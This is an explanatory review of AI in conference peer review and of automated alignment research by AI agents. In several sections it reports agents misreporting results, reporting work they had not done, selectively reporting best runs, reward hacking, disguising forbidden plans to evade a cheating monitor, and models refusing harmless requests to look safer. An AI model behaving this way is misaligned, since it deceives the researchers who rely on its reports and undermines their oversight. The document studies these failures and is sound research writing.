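Human reviewers of the same paper agree only weakly. Among ICLR 2027 submissions with three reviews, Guo found a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) estimated by simulation that if ICLR had reviewed its accepted papers from 2020 again, it would have accepted 66% of them, down from 75% for 2017.

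A single model repeats its own verdicts much more reliably than that, but the comparison is uneven because the human figures come from different people, while the Auckland figures come from ten runs of one model. None of these studies measured the closest human equivalent, which would be one person reviewing the same paper twice without remembering the first time.

A model can also score consistently because it gives nearly every paper the same score. Guo's twenty models together gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers of the same papers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of 24 papers. It and GPT-6 Astra gave a 1 or a 2 in 34 of 40 reviews even of papers that had won awards at major conferences.

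The models' rankings contain more information than their ratings. When Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 where each of 99 papers stood among all submissions, its answers correlated 0.44 with the average rating of two human reviewers. A third human reviewer's rating correlated 0.23 with the same average. Chance could only just explain the difference, so Opus 5.5 probably ranks papers at least as well as another human reviewer would. ICLR will announce its decisions on 16 December 2026, which should show whether the rankings also predict them.

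### AI-assisted reviews and acceptance

Reviewers can be unfair by accident, because they are inconsistent, or because they are biased towards particular papers. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of AI's effect on acceptance, analysed 28,028 reviews of 7,404 ICLR 2024 submissions. It estimated that reviewers had used AI in at least 15.8% of the reviews. When a paper had reviews written with and without AI, the AI-assisted one gave the higher score in 53.4% of comparisons, as Arbuzov and colleagues report.

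To estimate how AI-assisted reviews affect acceptance decisions, Russo and colleagues paired papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, where only one paper in each pair had an AI-assisted review. The acceptance rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for papers with an AI-assisted review, and 4.9 points higher among those with borderline scores.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because matching can't remove differences the researchers didn't measure. The ICML 2026 trial found no effect of its two rules on acceptance, but it could easily have missed a boost of this size, so the two results are compatible. Neither shows how the 2026 models affect decisions. Guo's results suggest that any such bias could change direction from one model version to the next.

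### Preference for AI-written papers

If AI reviewers prefer AI-written prose, authors who use AI have an unfair advantage. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for such a preference in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. They counted a text as AI-assisted if the mixture estimate put its AI share above 15%. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, the average ratings on a ten-point scale were:

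| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both groups of papers, but the increase seemed to be 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Adjusting for subject area made almost no difference.

Sharma and colleagues then checked whether the quality of the papers explained the pattern. They used one human review of each paper to measure its quality and compared the remaining reviews. For weak papers, ratings were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human ones, but for good papers they were about equal. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so leniency towards all weak papers would look like a preference for AI-assisted ones.

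Reviews that GPT-4o wrote alone show this more clearly. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. A reviewer who ignored authorship and gave every paper 6.5 would exceed the human average in the table by 1.38 points for human-written papers and by 2.35 for AI-assisted ones.

When Sharma and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, the extra kindness towards AI-assisted papers shrank from 0.38 to 0.10 points, a difference that chance could explain. Paper quality therefore accounts for most of the apparent preference, but perhaps not all of it, because one of their regressions still found about half a point of extra kindness towards AI-assisted papers of middling quality. The same-paper comparison didn't confirm this, but it included only 131 AI-assisted papers in that range, so it could have missed a modest effect. A single human rating is also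 a poor measure of quality because reviewers agree so little.

Area chairs use AI too. Up to 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews showed substantial AI involvement, and papers with such a meta-review had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than others with similar scores. The chairs don't seem to have just copied a model's verdict. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write meta-reviews for 230 papers, it accepted 19.1% of them, while the chairs had accepted 46.5%.

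#### Recognised authors and admitted weaknesses

Hiding authors' names may not keep an AI reviewer from knowing who they are. When Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, it recognised 28 and named the right first author in all 27 cases where it offered a name. The older Opus 4.6 said it recognised 11 papers that already had decisions while reviewing them. It favoured accepting all 11, although its verdicts on similar papers predicted about five acceptances. Opus 5.5 showed no such favouritism. It recognised only 2 of 30 new submissions, so the risk mainly concerns papers that authors resubmit after an earlier version has become public.

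In one test, AI reviewers did not seem to penalize authors for admitting limitations or negative results. Guo deleted these admissions from 21 papers and compared the scores with those given after deleting background text of the same length. Deleting the admissions did not improve the papers' rankings by any of the three models tested.

### Should conferences automate review?

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They say automated review must, at a minimum, preserve the variety of expert opinion and prevent authors from raising their scores without improving their research. In their view, current systems do neither. Rewording a paper can raise its scores from AI reviewers without any change in the science.

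They respond to the objection that people are biased too by arguing that human biases differ. When several people review a paper, some of their errors cancel out, whereas a bias in a widely used model affects every paper it reviews in the same direction. The Wei study supports this, since eight models were worth no more than three people.

Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR 2026 decisions better than AI scores did. When they paired an accepted paper with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher human score 82% of the time and the higher AI score 71% of the time. This overstates the difference, because most of these papers probably had more human than AI reviews, and averaging several scores reduces noise.

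The main argument for using AI reviewers is that conferences are running out of human ones. Verma reports that AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Much of the work falls on overburdened early-career researchers. The AI reviews in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cost about 5.8 cents each.

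Gusev's figures suggest that having too few reviewers can do more harm than having similar ones. Between ICLR 2026 and 2027, reviews overlapped more, so a panel of three found about one fewer distinct problem. The average number of reviews per paper also fell from roughly four to three, and a fourth review would probably have added about five distinct problems. If the realistic alternative to an AI review is no review, a conference could miss more problems by refusing it than by accepting it.

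King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews were better than human reviews on every measure they could construct, even though the human reviewers were well-paid experts whose work editors and authors had rated unusually good. Even if this is true of most papers, it concerns the quality of single reviews, and three copies of an excellent reviewer would still miss the same flaws.

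Baumann and colleagues accept AI help for tasks whose results people can check quickly, such as finding invented references. They want organisers to test any tool before it can influence decisions, and to publish the instructions and model version they use. Guo's results show why the version matters. To address the shortage, they propose giving people more credit for careful reviewing, which may well improve reviews but is unlikely to keep pace with submissions that double in a year.

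Adding one labelled AI review to several human ones, as AAAI did, avoids most of the loss of independence, and area chairs can allow for the model's tendencies. This works only if humans wrote the other reviews. At ICLR 2027, MELD flagged both reviews in 40% of pairs. Some of those reviewers had only used AI to polish their text, but an area chair who sees three reviewers agree can no longer assume that three people reached that conclusion independently.

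## Do reviewers catch the errors in AI-written papers?

Reviewers miss many errors, whoever wrote the paper. In their report on the ICML 2026 trial, Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which researchers planted a flaw in a submission and only one of 79 reviews identified it. *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025) gives more detail from a talk by Shah, whose team ran the experiment. The team designed the error to be blatant, yet 54 reviewers didn't comment on that part of the paper, 19 considered it sound and one found it "really fishy". Makkuni doesn't account for the other five. Because the experiment tested a single flaw, it can't show how often reviewers miss errors in general.

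Published papers contain many errors. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) checked 49 papers on predicting software defects, looking only for simple arithmetical and statistical errors. They found such errors in 22 of the papers, all of which were written years before ChatGPT was released.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker built on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers published at ICLR, at NeurIPS and in TMLR. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as invalid derivations and tables that contradict the text. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The researchers examined 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed that 263 were real mistakes. Most were minor, but one mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results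 in an ICLR 2020 paper.

The average number of mistakes flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Bianchi and colleagues did not separate papers by whether their authors had used AI, so the rise doesn't show that AI caused more errors. Given these averages, an AI-written paper with a few mistakes may be no worse than a typical published one.

### Invented references

An invented reference is one of the easiest errors to verify. GPTZero, which sells a reference checker as well as an AI detector, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 invented references in 51 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Fortune (2026) reports that all of these papers had passed at least three reviewers.

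The software flags every reference it can't find online, including genuine but obscure ones. A person then compares each flagged reference's title, authors, journal and identifiers with real publications. Shmatko and colleagues counted only errors that are typical of language models, such as a real title with made-up authors, and left out misspellings and dead links. Some errors took little expertise to recognize, such as a reference that named its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith" and another that began "Firstname Lastname".

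A month earlier, GPTZero had reported about 50 invented references in papers under review for ICLR 2026, and said that three to five reviewers had missed each one. ICLR's organisers also had people check the papers that their own search flagged. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but it published the NeurIPS references in full, so anyone can look them up.

An invented reference shows that nobody checked that line of the bibliography, which is a reason to check the rest of the paper more carefully. It doesn't make the paper's results wrong. One team whose paper was listed replied that something had gone wrong when they generated the reference, and supplied the real publication they had meant to cite.

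A fabricated reference is weak evidence that AI wrote the paper. GPTZero ran its AI detector on the 51 papers with such references and labelled two as likely AI-generated and 20 as a mix of human and AI text. People may have written the other 29 themselves and used a model only for the references. A conference that checked references only in papers flagged by the detector would have missed more than half of these cases.

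### Placeholder results

Some results in the ICLR 2027 submissions that Shah collected may not exist, which is a more serious fault. He found the papers with an automated search, then read the matches and discarded many ambiguous ones. In at least ten of the twenty papers, a note describes reported numbers as simulated, predicted, provisional or otherwise not measured. Several others have "TBD" where a result should be. Two more mention "TBD" entries that Shah could not find, and he could not tell what the note in another meant.

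Shah also lists more than ten papers from arXiv. One reports in its abstract that its method proved 100.0% of the problems in one test and 90.6% in another, more than competing methods. The caption of the table with these numbers labels them a "Planning scenario, not measured results".

Language models often fill a draft with plausible numbers and a note to replace them, but people do this too, so the notes don't establish whether AI was involved. Shah cautions that they also don't establish whether anyone ran the experiments or whether the authors meant to mislead.

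Twenty papers are a tiny share of the more than 40,000 that ICLR reviewed. But the search could find only papers whose authors forgot to delete the note. If an author deletes the note and keeps the numbers, a reviewer who has only the PDF can't tell the paper from a normal one.

### AI-written papers under review

A few experiments have put entire AI-generated papers through review. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, the company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. Sakana's researchers found citation errors in the papers and judged that none of the papers was good enough for the main conference. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026)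 reports that an independent evaluation of the AI Scientist found invented numerical results and experiments that did not support the stated conclusions.

The workshop result shows that an AI-generated paper can pass review. But workshops are less selective than the main conference, and three papers are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference with AI authors and AI reviewers, is even less informative about human reviewers, because everyone knew that AI had produced the papers.

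More recent agents seem better at catching their own false results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote two machine learning papers on topics that human researchers had also written about. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. Seven of 11 people had predicted that the agents would select favourable results, but the agents dropped marketable claims and reported negative findings. Both papers still exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have desk-rejected them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount what appears to be the same experiment, in which the researchers who wrote the human papers rejected both AI-written papers because the agents had made little scientific progress.

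The largest test, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covered other computational sciences as well as machine learning. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents each wrote all 15 papers, and GPT-6 Astra then judged them along with their code and logs. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

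A paper failed if it broke any one of the integrity conditions, so the 114 failures are not a count of fraudulent papers. Some of the breaches were small, such as a claim of 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. Human authors make similar mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues found an ICLR 2022 paper that reported 500 optimisation steps in its text and 1,000 in a table. The number of failures also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six.

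GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers as well as the other agents', but Opus 5.5 also found the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest.

### What the code and logs reveal

Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke these integrity judgements down by the kind of condition:

| Condition | Share of checks failed |
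|---|---|
| The description of the method matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it had set out in advance | 27% |
| The paper describes only work the agent carried out | 26% |
| The comparison with other methods is honest | 8% |
| The paper does not report results selectively | 5% |
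| The code contains no pre-written results | 1% |

To find out where unsupported numbers came from, they then traced individual numbers in 18 of the papers by hand. After excluding settings and extraction errors, they had 211 numbers, 158 of which they could trace to the right result. Of the other 53, six were missing from the agent's files and 47 were real outputs that had been mislabeled. One paper reported a baseline's score as the score of the proposed method. Another reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as the size of an error, and a third presented the number of seconds a step had taken as a result.

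A careful reader can't tell that a number has been swapped if the wrong one is plausible and appears consistently throughout the paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that AI reviewers that read only the manuscript would have no way to notice even if every result in a set of comparison experiments were invented.

Selective reporting is even harder to detect. Suppose an agent's new method is no better than the old one, and chance moves the accuracy of each run by about one percentage point. If the agent runs the new method 20 times and the old one once, then reports the best of the 20, the new method will seem about 1.9 points better on average. Every number in the paper is real and the code works, but the other 19 runs appear only in the logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that agents in a test called InnovationEval did something similar, and that little of their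 claimed improvement remained after the evaluator removed the selection.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that AI auditors with access to the logs and code recognised each of the four problems studied much more accurately than auditors with only the paper. It recommends that conferences require complete logs and code with AI-generated papers. But logs help only if they are complete, and an agent or its user could leave out the failed runs.

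#### Tracing a number automatically

Automatically searching the agent's files for each number in the paper catches few unsupported numbers, because misattributed numbers are in the files too. In Alfaqeeh's samples, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Their own checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the result files. If C is the set of words in the paper and E the set of words in the file, the score is

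|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

With eight words in the paper, five in the file and three in common, the score is 3 / (√10 × √8), or about 0.34. The checker requires at least 0.12. It then repeats the calculation with ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original number only if it scores higher than all ten. This guards against files with so many similar results that almost any number would match.

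The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were traceable. But 80 of the 126 numbers it did not certify were also traceable, so a failure to certify does not show that a number is wrong. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. Among numbers that the researchers had not used to tune any method, 52 were accepted by both, and 51 of those were traceable. Using the two together therefore leaves people with fewer numbers to trace by hand.

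### How well AI checkers find errors

Most papers reach reviewers without logs, so a checker usually has to work from the text. A checker's recall is the share of a paper's errors that it finds, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Models have become much better at finding errors. *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023) gave GPT-4 thirteen short computer science papers with one planted error each, and GPT-4 found seven of the errors.

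In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 180 errors in 15 machine learning preprints. Some were subtle, such as a changed decimal, and others blatant, such as percentages adding up to more than 100. Three models reviewed the papers after receiving either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. The researchers also tested their own system, Skepthical, which looks up cited papers and checks equations and numbers with software.

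| Reviewer | Citation errors found | Numerical errors found | Mathematical errors found | All planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 28.9% | 80.0% | 77.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 57.8% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 13.3% | 55.6% | 40.0% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 57.8% | 84.4% | 77.8% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 0.0% | 4.4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
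| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 26.7% | 57.8% | 62.2% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 53.3% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 76.7% |

The last column also includes general errors, such as a method section that contradicts the results. The instructions mattered almost as much as the model. As in the AAAI test, models caught far fewer errors when they were simply asked for a review.

Higher recall can come with more false alarms. On the original papers, without planted errors, 9% of GPT-5.5's flags were clearly false with the short request and 13% with the long instructions, compared with 4% of Skepthical's. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. On the machine learning papers, 67% of those from the stronger systems were clearly false. But Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which of the mathematics flags were false, which may have favoured their system.

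Bianchi's checker had a precision of 83.2% on real papers, and more than half of its flags concerned mathematics, so it can't have been wrong about mathematics nearly that often. It found 60% of the 90 errors that the researchers had planted in their own papers. If both rates hold for published papers in general, the average of 4.66 flags per paper implies about 3.9 correct flags and 6.5 actual mistakes. These estimates are rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

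Flaws in reasoning seem harder to detect than wrong formulas or figures. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer caught 27% of the errors, but it used a small model, and the comparison did not include the strongest commercial models.

Combining several checkers helps with errors that only some of them find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the papers. This gap is worrying because an agent that leaves out its failed runs also commits an omission. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also accumulate if a conference pooled the checkers' output.

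### Cheap checks and replication

Some of these errors cost almost nothing to find, while others require someone to repeat the research:

| Error | What it takes to find it | What the check can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | A search for the publication | Whether a real reference supports the claim |
| Placeholder or blank result | A search of the text | Whether unmarked numbers come from an experiment |
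| Wrong sum, or a table that contradicts the text | Recalculation from the paper | Whether the underlying data are right |
| Real number attached to the wrong experiment | Labelled result files | Whether the experiment was well designed |
| Best of many runs presented as typical | Complete logs | How well the method does in new runs |
| Code that doesn't produce the reported result | Running the code again | Whether the finding holds with other data or code |

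Any conference could adopt the first three. Bianchi's checker cost less than $0.50 per paper, so running it on the 40,458 rated ICLR 2027 submissions would cost about $20,000. If its precision stayed the same, it would also raise roughly 32,000 false alarms, fewer than one per paper. Authors should get the results before they submit, since they can dismiss false alarms quickly.

A reference check should cover more than whether each publication exists. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that write and check papers, reports its developers' audit of one paper the system wrote. All nine references were real, but one had the wrong year and the paper misdescribed the content of two. The paper also presented hypotheses as findings. Checking only its numerical results would have missed all of these errors.

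The effort needed to catch an error rises quickly further down the table. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which compares agents' papers with their code, describes papers that name a real dataset when the code generates artificial data or uses only a small part of the dataset. An auditor can catch this by reading the code. In other cases, the code looks right but performs far worse than reported, and an auditor can discover this only by running it, sometimes for days on expensive hardware.

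Getting the same result by rerunning a paper's code is not a full replication. If the test questions leaked into the training data, the code will produce the same inflated score every time, and only a new test set will expose the error. Human research also has replication problems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models, in which none of the studies with runnable code reproduced fully.

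Simple checks may also make the remaining errors harder to notice. For now, a reviewer who finds an invented reference or a forgotten placeholder can tell that nobody read the paper carefully. Once authors run the same checks before submitting, those signs will disappear, even from papers whose results nobody has verified.

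## What has automated alignment research produced, and how was it checked?

Anthropic has published two studies in which Claude agents did alignment research. In spring 2026, the agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. In August, they looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. In both studies, a separate program calculated the scores, so an agent couldn't report the wrong score for its method. That error was common in the AI-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked. But a correctly reported score is still misleading if the agent raised it without solving the problem.

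### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those labels, including the wrong ones. The aim is for the stronger model to end up performing much better than the weak one.

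Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies was better. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered". If W is the teacher's accuracy, C the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels, and S the accuracy of a student trained with the method under test, the score is

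(S − W) / (C − W).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that brings the student to 75% recovers 15 points of the 20-point gap and scores 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on the problem in parallel, sharing their findings and code. They could send predictions to a server, which compared them with hidden correct labels and returned the score. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, they reached a score of 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. In the example above, the agents' student would be right 79.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the researchers' student.

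The agents had advantages in this comparison. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They also adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. However, the ability to run agents for so many hours is much of their appeal, since an agent cost only $22 an hour.

One of the agents' methods scored 0.75 by discarding half the training examples. It kept those whose weak labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the text, for instance because similar examples had the same label. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have.

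The agents needed some help to keep their ideas varied. When they all started without a direction, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as retraining the student on its own predictions, and their best score was a little under three times the human score. They did much better when each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

A held-out test is an independent check only if its results don't influence the method. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and they used the scores to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made their test set a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Part of the 0.97 may therefore be luck. The gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, so each percentage point gained by luck adds 0.05 to the score.

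The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, judging answers to mathematics problems and judging computer programs, and retuned only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

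A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, was less successful. The method improved the result on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, the trial used a different one, which had scored 0.78 on the original task. If the technical report is right, the trial doesn't show how well the 0.97 method would work on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that the way they adapted the method was to blame, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own judgements.

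#### Reward hacking

The agents also reward hacked, meaning they raised their scores without achieving what the scores were meant to measure. On the mathematics data, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents trained many versions of a model and kept the one that scored highest by chance, or used the server's feedback to work out some of the hidden labels.

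None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only if the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

New test questions did not always expose the shortcuts. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on questions the researchers had set aside to test generalisation, apparently because those questions contained the same patterns. To catch such a method, people have to inspect how it works as well as its score, as Anthropic recommends.

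### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic calls weak-to-strong supervision a "crisp" task because its result can be checked against a clear criterion. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten failures that already had benchmarks.

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or on a stronger model's answers, and another checked that the paper matched the code. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agent had to finish its paper before seeing any results, so it couldn't rewrite its reasoning to fit them.

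For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score of 1 the method had closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 43%. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the score is zero. An agent therefore gains little by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

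The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap:

| Alignment failure | What the agents optimised | Test kept from the agents | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Tests with a visible reward, and tests of tampering with a grading rubric | Text-adventure choices between reward and ethics | 96% |
| Deception: stating something it knows to be false under pressure | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench | 82% |
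| Prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in data | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | 79% |
| Jailbreaks: complying with a disguised harmful request | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | 67% |
| Social bias | Reference letters, professional biographies, racial stereotypes | Scenes with two people | 60% |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench questions on EU data protection rules | 57% |
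| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | 41% |
| Hallucination: making claims a source doesn't support | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, AbstentionBench, a test of stated confidence | SciQ | 39% |
| Sycophancy: giving in to a user's mistaken belief | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 26% |

These benchmarks are stand-ins for the behaviour that matters. MASK, for example, counts a model as lying if, under pressure, it contradicts a belief it stated in a neutral conversation. A model that misleads people by leaving something out might still pass. The power-seeking result is based largely on choices in text-adventure games.

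On all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the original model on a test the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then tried methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. Some hidden tests were more demanding than others. InjecAgent tested prompt injection in a new setting, where the model uses tools, while the tests for power seeking and privacy came from benchmarks the agents had already optimised for.

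Optimising several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. When agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

#### Audits by another model

Chen and colleagues also audited the models with Petri, a tool they used to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent scenarios, hold conversations with each model and rate the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. These ratings are the most independent check on the main study because the researchers did not use them to choose its methods. The trained models did better than the original models on almost every failure.

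The improvement in the audit did not always match the improvement on the benchmarks. In three-turn conversations about prompt injection, the average rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect 1 and close to the 79% on the benchmarks. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The two scales aren't equivalent, because the audit rates a hostile conversation by its worst moment, but someone who saw only the benchmark score would expect a much more honest model.

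The deception method in the middle of the agents' ranking did as well in the audit as the top-ranked method, so further gains on the benchmarks may have made little difference to behaviour elsewhere. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, which is too few to be sure.

#### Side effects and cheating

Anthropic overstates the result when it says in its summary that the fixes worked without degrading the models' capabilities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but their check could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If the methods had done no harm, chance should have raised some of those scores.

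Models can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents' highest-scoring submission scored 48.0 on a combined measure of ten safety problems. The researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission they accepted scored 21.6.

After each main run, an AI monitor searched the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases it flagged. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which produced a reported method. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Some others had imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. The count includes only cases the monitor recognised, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends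 to reveal such plans in its written reasoning.

#### A trial on a Claude model

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

In this trial, however, Sonnet 5 used the Petri ratings to choose between sets of training data, so Petri was no longer an independent check. A model trained to do well in one audit may match the released model in that audit but perform worse than it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues say the finding doesn't apply directly to overall alignment, since they measured only the failures they were trying to fix.

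### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had published a paper on one of the failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them with the same program. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven.

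The agents had a large advantage because they saw the score of every method they tried and could use it to improve. The human researchers submitted a written plan and never saw a result. An idea that failed the capability check or left one benchmark unimproved scored zero, and the researcher could not correct it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how well a method works.

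In Anthropic's deception results, the agents' advantage over humans depends heavily on which methods are compared. Anthropic reports that the best agent methods from several runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while all six human ideas closed an average of 20%. When it compares the best agent method with the best human proposal, the agent method does only 20% better.

The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, so their early ideas were usually no better. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both, at their core, trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives in a neutral conversation. The study is therefore better evidence that agents are good at trial and error than that they have better ideas than people.

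Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups reached similar scores, so the human ideas didn't help much. The agents mostly refined methods that were already common in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is a published technique.

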